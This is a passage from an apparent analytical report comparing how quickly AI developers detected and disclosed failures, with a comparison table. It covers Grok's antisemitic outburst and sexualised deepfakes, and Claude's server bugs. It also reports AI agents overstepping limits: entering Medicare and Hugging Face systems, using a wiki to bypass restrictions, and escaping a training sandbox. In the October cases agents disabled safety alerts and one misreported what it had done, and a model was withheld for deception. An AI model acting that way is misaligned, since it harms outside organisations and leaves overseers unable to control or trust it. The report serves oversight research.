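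To find which lines caused the bad replies, xAI ran what it called "multiple ablations and experiments". An ablation removes one part of a system to check whether a fault persists. Here that means removing a line, giving the model the same threads again and counting the bad replies. If they disappear without the line about tone and return when it is restored, that line contributes to them.

The method is sound, and xAI's explanation is the most specific of the three companies' about the exact words at fault. But the method can miss causes when instructions interact. If either of two lines is enough to cause the fault, removing them one at a time changes nothing, so neither appears to be the cause. Testing every combination would avoid this, but a prompt of 20 lines has more than a million combinations, so engineers have to choose which ones to try. xAI didn't publish its results, so it's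 not clear how it chose or how large the effects were.

### How well the explanation holds up

xAI stressed that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". In one sense this is probably right, since by xAI's account the update changed the instructions and not the model. But it was the model that produced Hitler worship when the instructions called for an engaging tone and a little offence. An ablation can't show how much the model contributed, because it varies the instructions and leaves the model the same. xAI would have had to try the same lines on a different model too.

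OpenAI had also instructed GPT-4o to mirror the user's "vibe", and it concluded that this instruction did not cause the model's sycophancy. This suggests that the model mattered in Grok's case. The comparison is loose, because people write different things in private chats than in arguments on X. Still, one can't predict the effect of an instruction to mirror the user from its wording alone.

Musk's remarks fit poorly with the company's claim. His first, reported by Czopek, was that Grok had been "too compliant" with users, which could describe either the instructions or the model. But on 12 July, as people were reading xAI's thread, he wrote on X that the system prompt could not overcome faults in the foundation model, the trained model underneath. That is nearly the opposite of what his company had just said. The 8 July statement had also referred to updating the model. The code update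 probably triggered the outburst and the model made it possible, which would reconcile these accounts but would make "independent" a misleading word.

The historian Angus Johnston raised a different objection, that Grok had introduced antisemitic themes unprompted. If so, mirroring hateful posts can't explain those replies. xAI's account partly addresses this, since xAI said the line about being engaging could produce controversial opinions by itself. But in the thread's summary, which most news reports repeated, xAI blamed the influence of other people's posts.

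The timing also complicates xAI's explanation. According to Daily Dot, people looking for strange replies on 8 July found some from 5 July, before the update that xAI blamed went live late on 7 July. Mowshowitz's *No, Grok, No* likewise treats the weekend's upgrade and the MechaHitler posts as two stages: "It did not go great. Then it got worse." The early replies were milder, so the update may still have caused the outburst, but they suggest that Grok had already started to misbehave under instructions xAI had chosen deliberately.

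The public record of those instructions complicates the story further. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reports that after the antisemitic posts, xAI removed the permission to be politically incorrect from the prompt for Grok 3, its model at the time. xAI evidently thought the line might be dangerous, yet it is not one of the three that the thread blames, although the first of those says nearly the same thing. Perhaps xAI tested the public line and found it harmless. But if xAI left that line in place while it removed the others, its ablations would show only that the old instructions did harm in combination with the new one. If the old and new instructions pushed Grok in the same direction and each was tolerable alone, the failure would resemble OpenAI's best guess about its own update in April.

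Max Read's *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?* relays a theory from Wyatt Walls, who probes language models as a hobby, that the bot was no longer running on Grok 3. Early in the episode, it answered a question about Jeffrey Epstein as if it were Musk. Grok 4, which xAI launched that week, also tended to consult Musk's views, so Walls suspected that xAI had quietly put it on X before the announcement. If he was right, xAI changed the model and the instructions within days of each other, and its claim about independence would be much harder to defend. But the theory rests on one shared quirk, and xAI's edit to the Grok 3 prompt is evidence against it.

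xAI's explanation is probably correct about what set off the outburst of 8 July. The outburst's start and end fit the 16 hours, and the lines xAI blamed would plausibly have such an effect. The explanation is less convincing about why the bot was so easy to set off.

### The promises of May, under test

The promise to publish the prompts did some good, because outsiders could read the line about politically incorrect claims within days and connect it to the bot's outputs. Journalists did so before xAI had explained anything. But the lines that xAI later blamed reached the model through old code, so the prompt on GitHub on the morning of 8 July evidently didn't include all of the bot's instructions. xAI's remedy, according to the thread reproduced on the web page *Groks instructies*, was to remove the deprecated code, rebuild the system around it and publish the new prompt.

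It's less clear what happened to the promised review. xAI didn't call the 7 July change unauthorised, as it had with the changes in February and May, so whoever made it was presumably allowed to. A reviewer may have approved the update without noticing the old instructions. Or the new rule may have covered only edits to the prompt, while this was a code change that also brought in a prompt. In that case xAI could have kept its promise to the letter without preventing the problem it was meant to prevent. xAI also said in the thread that it follows standard procedures before releasing changes to the bot. Either those procedures didn't include testing the bot's replies to hateful threads, or nobody acted on the results.

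The round-the-clock team should have made a difference in monitoring. The update went live at about 11 p.m., and xAI says it noticed the problem "on the morning of July 8". If that means between 6 a.m. and noon, xAI took 7 to 13 hours to detect the problem. That would be respectable for most software, but it is disappointing for a team meant to cover the hours when others sleep.

The delay that followed reflects worse on xAI. The company says it "immediately began investigating", but it didn't suspend the bot's replies until about 3:13 p.m. Even if it noticed the fault as late as noon, the bot kept posting for another three hours, and if it noticed at 6 a.m., for nine. The bot was praising Hitler, and xAI could have switched it off without first finding the cause.

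The size of the staff may explain some of this. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that the team responsible for preventing major harms from Grok had two or three people for most of 2025. Staffing a single monitoring position around the clock takes more than four people working 40 hours a week. The monitoring team may have been separate, so this doesn't prove that xAI never built it. But a company with two or three people on safety was unlikely to have many more monitoring replies overnight.

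xAI does deserve credit for the length of the exposure. About 16 hours passed between the faulty update and the suspension, against up to five days for GPT-4o and up to two weeks for Bing Chat. Suspending the replies also stopped the harm completely, which neither OpenAI's stopgap prompt nor Microsoft's turn limits did. (It wasn't a rollback. xAI switched the bot off and then changed the system behind it.)

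### Grok 4 in its first week

On 15 July, three days after the apology, xAI announced that it had spotted and mitigated "a couple of issues" with Grok 4. According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), the model had no surname, so when a user asked for one, it searched the internet, found the viral posts about MechaHitler and gave that as its name. xAI also said that when a user asked what the model thought, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions and searched for what xAI or Musk had said on the subject, to align itself with the company.

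The first of these resulted directly from the July posts. X had deleted many of them, but people were already discussing them widely online, and a model that searches for itself will find what people say about it. As in July, text written by strangers passed too easily into the bot's answers, but this time the model relied on a search result about itself rather than following an instruction to copy the tone of a thread.

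The second problem has no such link, which undermines the idea that instructions explain everything Grok does. According to The Decoder, Grok 4's official prompt told it to consult sources representing all sides on contentious topics and did not mention Musk's opinions. The model still looked up his opinions on political questions, though not when asked for the best type of mango. Willison's explanation is that the model had information that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, and that this led it to search for his views when asked for an opinion. If so, removing lines from the prompt one at a time would not have found the cause, because no line contained it.

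xAI again corrected the prompt. The new version said that answers should come from the model's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of past versions of Grok, of Musk or of xAI, as MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* reports. It kept the permission to make politically incorrect claims, provided they were well substantiated, a permission xAI had just taken away from Grok 3. The instructions for the bot on X also stayed close to their earlier spirit. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* describes them as telling it to avoid simply echoing consensus views, to trust its own "knowledge and values" and to assume bias in the media and on X.

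xAI had plausible reasons to keep these lines in the prompt. An instruction to make claims only with good evidence differs from an order to be engaging and offensive, and a company may want a chatbot that disagrees with newspapers. By 11 July, in the Times comparison, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, though its answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left. Changing the prompt has a strong but imprecise effect on Grok's answers, and xAI continued to use it as its main tool for both steering and repairing the chatbot.

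xAI's failure to catch Grok 4's problems before release is hard to excuse. "What do you think?" must be among the most common questions people ask a chatbot. Any test that put a few dozen political questions to the model and checked its searches would have shown it looking up Musk's views. xAI could also have asked the new model what it was called. Few developers would think to ask for a surname, but xAI had just had a week of headlines about the name its chatbot gave itself.

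### The sexualised images of winter 2025–26

In late 2025 and early 2026, users on X found that they could reply to a photograph of a real person with a few words and have Grok generate an image of that person undressed. Most of the victims were women, and some were children. Vergnolle puts the number of images amounting to child sexual abuse material at 23,000 or more.

AI Forensics, a research group, examined 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the week of 25 December to 1 January. It found that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. Of these, 81% showed people presenting as women, and 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. A Google model estimated the ages. Images of people in minimal attire aren't necessarily illegal, so these figures measure something broader than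 Vergnolle's, but they do show that making such images was an ordinary use of the tool that week. The images also depicted over 350 public figures, about a third of them politicians.

The July outburst and the image episode had largely different causes. In the image episode, Grok could edit photographs of real people and had too few safeguards against sexual requests. No deprecated code was involved, and nobody has blamed an instruction to copy the tone of a thread. Calling both cases excessive compliance, in line with Musk's July remark, explains little, because the term fits almost any chatbot that obeys a bad request. In both cases, xAI connected a powerful feature to an account that posts automatically on X without first establishing what people would do with it.

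The episode may not have been an accident. xAI had advertised a "spicy mode" for its image and video tool, and Vergnolle argues that Grok's guardrails were removed, or never built, in the name of "speed, edginess, and market value". Her article is an opinion piece about a study she hasn't yet published, and some of her evidence comes from claims in lawsuits. But her main point is persuasive, because a company that sells explicit images as a feature should expect people to ask for them.

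The response was also much slower than in July. X confirmed measures against such editing only in mid-January, after about three weeks of exposure counting from the first day of the AI Forensics sample, compared with 16 hours in July. X's first public position was that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, as Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports. This put the blame on users, whom the company had thanked in July for catching the fault. Musk answered public concern with laughing emojis, according to UNN's *European Commission and UK demand explanations from X over AI-generated sexualized images*.

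Difficulty of detection can't explain why the company responded differently. These images were as public as the posts about Hitler, and any user could recognise the fault from a single image. The company saw the problem but at first did not treat it as its responsibility. It restricted the feature only after regulators on two continents demanded explanations.

The restriction also did not fully work. According to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*, Reuters found that Grok still generated sexualised images of people on request, even when the user said the person had not consented.

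### Regulators up to December 2026

The British regulator Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026, gave it four days to answer and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in severe cases ask a court to block the site. When X announced its restrictions, Ofcom called them a "welcome development" but kept the case open, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*. The UK's Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, also began an inquiry. French ministers complained to prosecutors, and India's government demanded an explanation.

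Ofcom also announced in February that its researchers would spend two months testing X, and Grok on X, from accounts and devices under its control, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*. This step was unusual among these cases because a public authority could compare a company's description of its fix with what the product did. The evidence about Bing Chat and GPT-4o came from the companies, users and journalists.

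Ten months on, Ofcom has not issued even provisional findings, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October. It has narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. During the investigation, Ofcom discovered an unrelated fault that in certain circumstances let accounts without a verified age see pornography on X. X fixed it at once, and Ofcom then stopped pursuing the child-protection part of the case without making a finding.

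British law also covers only some chatbots. The Online Safety Act applies to those that let users interact with one another, offer search or produce pornography, as Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains, so Ofcom can investigate Grok's account on X but not the making of illegal images in Grok's separate app. Ofcom has relied on persuasion to change the app, with some success. Its October update reports that the company, now called SpaceXAI, blocked images of real people in revealing clothes in January and has since stopped users with British internet addresses from viewing or making pornography with the app. The company has also restricted sexual conversations with its "companion" characters in the UK. The restrictions added since January apply only in the UK.

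The same update describes a separate commitment X made in May 2026 to review user reports of hate and terror content within 24 hours on average. X's first quarterly figures meet that target, but Ofcom still doubts that X is taking down the illegal material effectively.

The European Commission has gone no further than Ofcom. In January it ordered X to keep all internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. As of 3 December its investigation was still undecided. In December 2025, before it took up the images, the Commission had fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large platforms. Infokava's *EU accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users* reports that it has fined only one other company under the law.

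Vergnolle's research points to an earlier failure in X's own risk reports. The Act requires X to assess the risks of its service every year, and none of the three reports it has published mentions Grok as a risk. One report calls child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rates its spread as a low risk. Leaving Grok out is hard to excuse after the outputs of May and July 2025. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect at the start of December 2026, and Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new rule or should have enforced the ones it had. The ban at least removes the argument over whether Grok belongs in X's reports.

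The newest case is Grok Bot, an AI agent that carries out tasks for users on X. Gerke's *Irische Datenschützer stoppen Grok-Training* reports that from late October 2026 X trained its models on information the agent had gathered about other people, which could include a message or photograph that a user had given it for a task. Ireland's Data Protection Commission objected, and by 17 November X had confirmed that it had suspended the practice, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026). The regulator had made X suspend a similar use of Europeans' data in 2024 and had opened an inquiry into training on public posts in April 2025, so the company had reason to ask before it started. The cause was unrelated to July's, but X had again gone ahead with a release before settling an obvious question. The practice lasted about three weeks at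 most, but the people whose messages X was using had no strange reply to screenshot, and most of them had no way of knowing about it.

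## Failures that were harder to see and took longer to find

People may have caught the failures of Bing Chat, GPT-4o and Grok quickly because strange replies gave the public something to report. If so, failures without strange replies should last longer. Other incidents from 2025 and 2026 allow a rough test, but they aren't a random sample. They include only failures that somebody eventually found and dated, and nearly all happened at OpenAI and Anthropic, which both publish incident reports.

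### Three bugs in Claude's servers

In early August 2025, users started to complain that Claude, Anthropic's assistant, was giving worse answers than before. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes this to three bugs in the infrastructure that runs the models, none of which made Claude threaten or flatter anyone. All three got past Anthropic's checks, which were much the same as the ones OpenAI had relied on in April: benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and a trial release to a small "canary" group.

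The longest-lasting bug was a routing error. From 5 August, Anthropic's software sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for an upcoming feature, a context window of a million tokens. (The context window is the amount of text a model can process at once, measured in tokens, which are words and word fragments.) At first this affected 0.8% of requests to the model. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, which unintentionally sent more requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The error affected few requests made through Amazon's or Google's cloud services, and on Amazon's the share peaked at 0.18%.

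About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. The error initially affected 0.8% of requests, but programmers send a lot of them. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, someone who sent 45 would have a 30% chance of hitting the error at least once (1 − 0.992^45 ≈ 0.30). The chances weren't actually independent, because once the software had sent a user to a wrong server, it tended to send the follow-up messages there too. As a result, some people got a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

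The most visible bug began on 25 August, when Anthropic misconfigured some servers and the models on them occasionally assigned a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. An answer to a question in English might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and code might contain obvious syntax errors. The bug affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic rolled back the change.

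A repair exposed the remaining bug. A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token and picking one of the most likely. In December 2024 Anthropic noticed that its software sometimes dropped the most probable token under certain settings, and engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025 they rewrote this part of the code and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the root cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, and once it was gone, the shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the bug behaved differently when engineers switched on debugging tools.

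Anthropic rolled this change back for Haiku 3.5, a smaller model, on 4 September. Willison (2025) recorded that by 9 September the company listed the problem as resolved for Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4. Anthropic then noticed user reports about Opus 3 that were consistent with the same bug. It rolled the change back for Opus 3 on 12 September and added the model to its status log, *Model output quality* (2025), the same day.

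Because the bugs overlapped, they allow a small comparison within one company. The text corruption, which an ordinary user could recognise from one answer, lasted eight days. The routing error, which only made answers worse, lasted 30 days before Anthropic deployed a fix, and the fix took up to two more weeks to reach every platform. This fits the expectation that failures last longer when they are harder to see. But Anthropic was already investigating complaints by the end of August, so the text corruption may have been fixed quickly as much because of its timing as because the Thai characters were easy to spot.

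### Why tests and complaints did not isolate the bugs

Anthropic's evaluations didn't detect the decline that users were reporting. The company says this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and can still give a correct final answer. The decline may also have been too small for the tests to detect. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model answers 80% of test questions correctly and that going to the wrong server cuts this to 40%. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall score drops by about a third of a percentage point. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone typically moves the score by more than a point. To detect a drop that small (at two standard errors), engineers would have to compare two runs of about 125,000 questions each.

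In the worst hour, when 16% of requests were misrouted, the same score would have dropped by more than six points. A test of ordinary size would detect that drop, provided it ran on the servers that handled users' requests. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, which suggests that its earlier tests did not fully cover them.

Some users always think that a chatbot has become worse, and Anthropic at first couldn't distinguish the new complaints from this normal variation. Each bug also produced different symptoms, at different rates on different platforms, so the reports contradicted one another. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately linked them to that day's routine traffic change. Privacy controls also limit engineers' access to conversations that users haven't submitted as feedback. These controls are worth having,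 but they leave the company with little evidence to investigate when users don't report bad answers.

Users still noticed first. Anthropic began investigating in late August, about three weeks after the routing error began, because user reports kept coming and grew in number. With GPT-4o, OpenAI responded after a weekend of user screenshots.

Developers can also search old conversations for failures that nobody reported. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes using AI models to find conversations in which the user's mood got worse and assess whether ChatGPT may have caused it. The company does this in bulk, using conversations from users who allow it, and groups the results into common themes. The method could help find bugs like Anthropic's, which annoyed people, but it would be less useful against sycophancy because flattery tends to improve a user's mood.

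Some mistakes may not show up in any conversation. According to the newsletter Ninzaverse, OpenAI admitted that it had broken one of its own safety rules across at least seven released GPT-5 models, and that this went on for months until somebody built an automatic check for it. A newsletter is a weak source for such a claim, but if the claim is true, users had little chance of reporting the mistake, because it was in how OpenAI trained the models and not necessarily in what the models wrote.

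### Agents that reached other people's systems

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, for example by running code or visiting websites. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents they were training or testing had got into other people's systems. Often nobody reads an agent's output as it works, so the first person able to notice a problem is an employee checking logs or someone who runs the affected system.

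On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending gained access to non-public files in Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Services Australia, the government agency that runs the service, learned of this only from OpenAI, which took 54 days to notice. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* dates the discovery to 11 August. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament, says OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

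OpenAI then took about another month to tell the agency. On 10 September, 84 days after the access, it emailed a public inbox for security tips. Staff checked that inbox once a day, and the message waited for about a day and a half. The agency confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. Like Deepa Gupta's 2022 complaint about Sydney, this report of a misbehaving AI system sat in a public channel until somebody looked, but this one came from the developer.

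The public learned of the Medicare case in late September, from Prime Minister Anthony Albanese. On 16 September, OpenAI had published six reports on concerning model behaviour from the previous six months, alongside *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. According to *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* (Tom's Hardware, 2026), the Medicare case didn't appear to be among those reports, and the framework puts cases affecting third parties on a slower track.

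It makes sense to keep a security hole secret until its owner has closed it, but that doesn't justify waiting a month to tell the owner. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that it had planned to finish investigating before briefing the agencies in full. The company concedes that it should have shared its early results sooner. It found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

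Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, detected an attack faster because it was monitoring its own systems. AI agents attacked those systems from 11 to 13 July, and the company's monitoring, which uses language models to separate real warnings from noise, flagged the intrusion within days. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the attack public on 16 July, when the company still did not know which model had powered it. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the attack as apparently one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack.

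That same day OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents. It had begun investigating after a security alert on 19 July about unusual activity in its own systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI notified Hugging Face and went public on 21 July. OpenAI thus recognised the failure nine days after the attack began and four days after Hugging Face had announced it.

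Counted from the first signs, the lag is much longer. In late May a team inside OpenAI had seen an agent exchanging messages without permission, and instances of forbidden internet access. On 5 July, after an outage, the company opened a security incident, but the significance of the agents' communication was not apparent to the leaders who handled it. They repaired the immediate damage, and the evaluations resumed. The attack on Hugging Face followed within a week. Mikhail Parakhin's team at Microsoft had also lacked information that existed elsewhere in the company, but OpenAI's warning came from its own staff and not from one user on a support forum. (METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups, later published their own investigation of the agents' behaviour.)

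When Hugging Face's staff submitted the attack logs to commercial AI models for analysis, the providers' filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff instead used an open-weight model on their own machines, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

OpenAI's agents also left public traces that hardly anyone saw, because they were on a little-used wiki. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The wiki's administrator seems to have noticed first, as eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* cites evidence that someone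 was already deleting the pages on 19 June. The researchers published their findings 11 weeks later, on 4 September, and the next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode.

Anthropic's agents had also broken into outside systems. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, from July 2026, dates the earliest breach to April. Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July, at least three months after the first one happened. This was nine days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, and that scandal may have prompted Anthropic to check its own logs, though this is a guess.

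More cases may well follow. According to Mediafax, by late September OpenAI had notified dozens of organisations about agents that had bypassed security controls or had other unwanted effects on their systems, and it expected its review to last for months. OpenAI found the Medicare case because it reviewed old activity after the Hugging Face incident. This gives advocates of iterative deployment some support, since one visible failure helped to uncover less visible ones.

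### Failures that OpenAI caught itself

The best examples of internal monitoring also come from OpenAI. In July 2026 the company described a model built to work on its own for very long periods, which had disproved a mathematical conjecture. During limited internal use, the model took unwanted actions that existing evaluations hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to retain its instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the whole session, not just single actions, and can pause it.

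Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI had given the model to few users, monitored it closely and paused access before any wider release, which is close to what advocates of iterative deployment recommend.

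Even so, one of the failures had reached outsiders. OpenAI was evaluating the model internally on a public contest for training a small language model, and had told it to report the results only on the company's Slack. The model also posted them publicly on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but several contestants had already seen it, and six later record submissions cite it, including one from Claude Opus 4.7, a rival company's model. The leak did no obvious harm, since the contestants benefited, but they still knew the method after the post was closed. If the model had published something dangerous, a pause would also have come too late.

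OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the day it traced the Hugging Face attack to its agents. It had been monitoring the long-running model closely, but for days it did not recognise what other models in security evaluations were doing. Good monitoring in one part of a company is therefore weak evidence of good monitoring elsewhere in it.

The difference between detection and correction is clearer in the event of 20 September 2026, when an agent in an OpenAI training run contacted an outside chatbot, although its environment was supposed to prevent this. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and about two and a half hours passed before someone stopped the run by hand. OpenAI noticed the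 problem almost at once but was slow to stop it, the reverse of Microsoft's response to Bing Chat.

The direct harm was probably slight, since the agent was trying to work out who had written a blog post. But when OpenAI looked further, it found similar cases, some of which the monitor had rated as less severe than they were. According to Mediafax, some alerts had classed an attempt to reach the outside as unsuccessful merely because the agent hadn't obtained the information it wanted. The 15-minute figure therefore describes a case the monitor handled well, not its usual performance. OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models while it tested its fixes, and decided not to resume training the model involved.

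GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of prevention. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026 but cancelled the launch in September, so the public never had the model. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*, OpenAI cancelled because the model reportedly showed more deception than its predecessors in internal tests. A Reuters summary of the original Wall Street Journal report gives a related reason, that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

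The cancellation is also relevant to OpenAI's May 2025 promise to treat deception and other faults as grounds for blocking a launch. This time outsiders heard about a blocked launch, and it involved a flagship product in a highly competitive market. The September pause and the scrutiny that followed the earlier incidents may have influenced the decision, so it isn't certain that OpenAI would have done the same without them.

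In two later cases, on 3 and 6 October, OpenAI agents working on internal coding tasks weakened the system that flags misbehaviour. One turned off the system's alerts to the security team, and the other left the monitoring out of a program and gave a false account of what it had done. OpenAI detected both cases on the day they happened and disclosed them on 20 October, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026). Neither reached the severity level that would have stopped the work automatically. OpenAI has since strengthened an automatic reviewer so that it can halt such changes.

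As far as is known, neither case affected anyone outside the company. *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that OpenAI listed no outside parties and said it did not yet have "a satisfying explanation" for the behaviour. The models involved, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, were already available to the public, so the tests that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra had not kept every deceptive model off the market. Mynavi News also reports several earlier cases in which deployments had started with monitoring disabled. Such a fault is especially troublesome because it can hide others. A developer that has lost its alerts cannot tell from their absence whether its agents are behaving well.

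### The cases side by side

The Claude routing error and the Medicare access fit the prediction that quiet failures take longer to find, but the events of 20 September and October do not. OpenAI had a monitor for those events and found them within a day, without any screenshots. The fastest detection came after the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI said it was investing much more computing power in monitoring its models' reasoning. This is reasonable evidence that OpenAI learned, although the monitor's low ratings in similar cases weaken that evidence.

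Visibility doesn't guarantee a quick response either, as X's delay of about three weeks over Grok's sexualised images showed.

In the table, the detection lag ends when the developer recognises the failure, even if a user or victim noticed earlier. For agents that entered outside systems, the exposure time covers the known period of access.

| Failure | Conspicuous or quiet | First detector | Detection lag | Exposure time |
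|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat's hostile replies, 2022–23 | Conspicuous | A user in the Indian trial | About a week from launch; about 12 weeks from the first known complaint | Up to two weeks after launch, plus the trial |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Conspicuous once users shared outputs | Expert testers before release, then users | About three days | Up to five days |
| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | Conspicuous | Users of X | Roughly 7 to 13 hours | About 16 hours |
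| Grok's sexualised images, 2025–26 | Conspicuous | Users of X | Unclear | At least three weeks |
| Claude routing error, August 2025 | Quiet | Users, whose reports were hard to interpret | Between three weeks and 30 days | 30 days; up to six weeks on some platforms |
| Claude text corruption, August 2025 | Conspicuous, but rare | Unclear | Up to eight days | Eight days |
| Claude token-selection bug, August 2025 | Quiet | Anthropic for Haiku 3.5; users for Opus 3 | Up to 10 days for Haiku 3.5; up to 18 for Opus 3 | The same |
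| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal, June 2026 | Quiet | OpenAI, in a review of old activity | 54 days | Access on one day; agency not told for 84 days |
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Conspicuous to the victim, quiet to OpenAI | Hugging Face | Nine days from the attack; about eight weeks from the first internal sighting | About three days |
| OpenAI agents on DSEwiki, 2026 | Quiet, though public | Apparently the wiki's administrator | Unknown | Unknown |
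| Anthropic agents in three organisations, from April 2026 | Quiet | Unclear | Up to three or four months | Unknown |
| OpenAI's long-running model, 2026 | Quiet | OpenAI, in monitored internal use | Unknown | A public post, which OpenAI closed quickly |
| OpenAI training run, 20 September 2026 | Quiet | Automated monitor | About 15 minutes | Nearly three hours |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Quiet | Internal tests | Before release | No public release |
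| OpenAI agents that weakened monitoring, October 2026 | Quiet | OpenAI | Same day | No outside exposure known |

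## What the published postmortems disclosed, and who could check them

Most of what outsiders know about these failures comes from the companies responsible for them. Those companies usually hold the logs, run the investigations and decide how much to describe, so the value of a postmortem depends on what it contains and whether anyone else can check it.

### What a useful postmortem contains

Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its online services running, routinely write postmortems. *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter from a 2016 book on their work, calls for a record of the incident, its impact, what staff did to resolve it, the root causes and the follow-up actions to prevent a repeat.

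Google's *Example Postmortem* illustrates the format with an invented outage. The discovery of a new Shakespeare sonnet sets off a rush of searches that takes down a Shakespeare search service for 66 minutes, and about 1.21 billion queries are lost. In the minute-by-minute timeline, the outage begins at 14:54 and an engineer receives the alerts at 14:55, so detection takes one minute. The engineers distinguish the hidden bug from the surge in traffic that triggered it. Each of the nine corrective actions has an owner and is marked "done" or "to do". The engineers also list where they got lucky.

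Action items are the part of a postmortem that most often goes wrong. *Postmortem Action Items* (Lunney, Lueder and Beyer, 2017) recommends making each one actionable, specific and bounded, so that anyone can tell when it is finished. A later Google chapter, also called *Postmortem Culture*, criticises a bad postmortem for using vague verbs such as "improve" and for planning to make people less error-prone. Inside a company, a priority and a tracking number keep an action from being forgotten, but a public promise needs a date for that purpose.

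The later chapter also gives an example of evidence that a company learned from a postmortem. Google's engineers once tried to retire a single rack of servers, and when the attempt failed, they tried again. The software received an empty list of machines, treated it as "no filter", and within minutes erased the disks of every machine of that type worldwide. A similar incident happened three years later, but changes made after the first postmortem greatly limited the damage.

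For a chatbot launch, a postmortem should also cover what nearly stopped the failure, because a tester's objection may have been the only check that worked. In one of Google's sample conversations, an executive asks why nobody listened to the person who must have known beforehand, and an engineer suggests asking instead whether there were warning signs and why staff dismissed them. Google avoids blaming individuals because people who fear punishment hide problems, but a company can follow that rule and still say which job had the authority to approve a launch.

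Senior engineers at Google review every draft postmortem, but they work for the same company as the people whose work they review. In American aviation, a separate federal agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates crashes. It can demand records and testimony, and it publishes its own findings. Airlines and manufacturers contribute experts but don't write the analysis, and an airline can't decide that a crash needs no explanation.

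### How the companies' documents compare

Four documents cover the chatbot episodes: Microsoft's post on the first week of the new Bing, OpenAI's two posts on GPT-4o, and xAI's thread of 12 July 2025. "None known" appears in the last column because xAI may have given details elsewhere.

| | Microsoft, February 2023 | OpenAI, 29 April 2025 | OpenAI, 2 May 2025 | xAI, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
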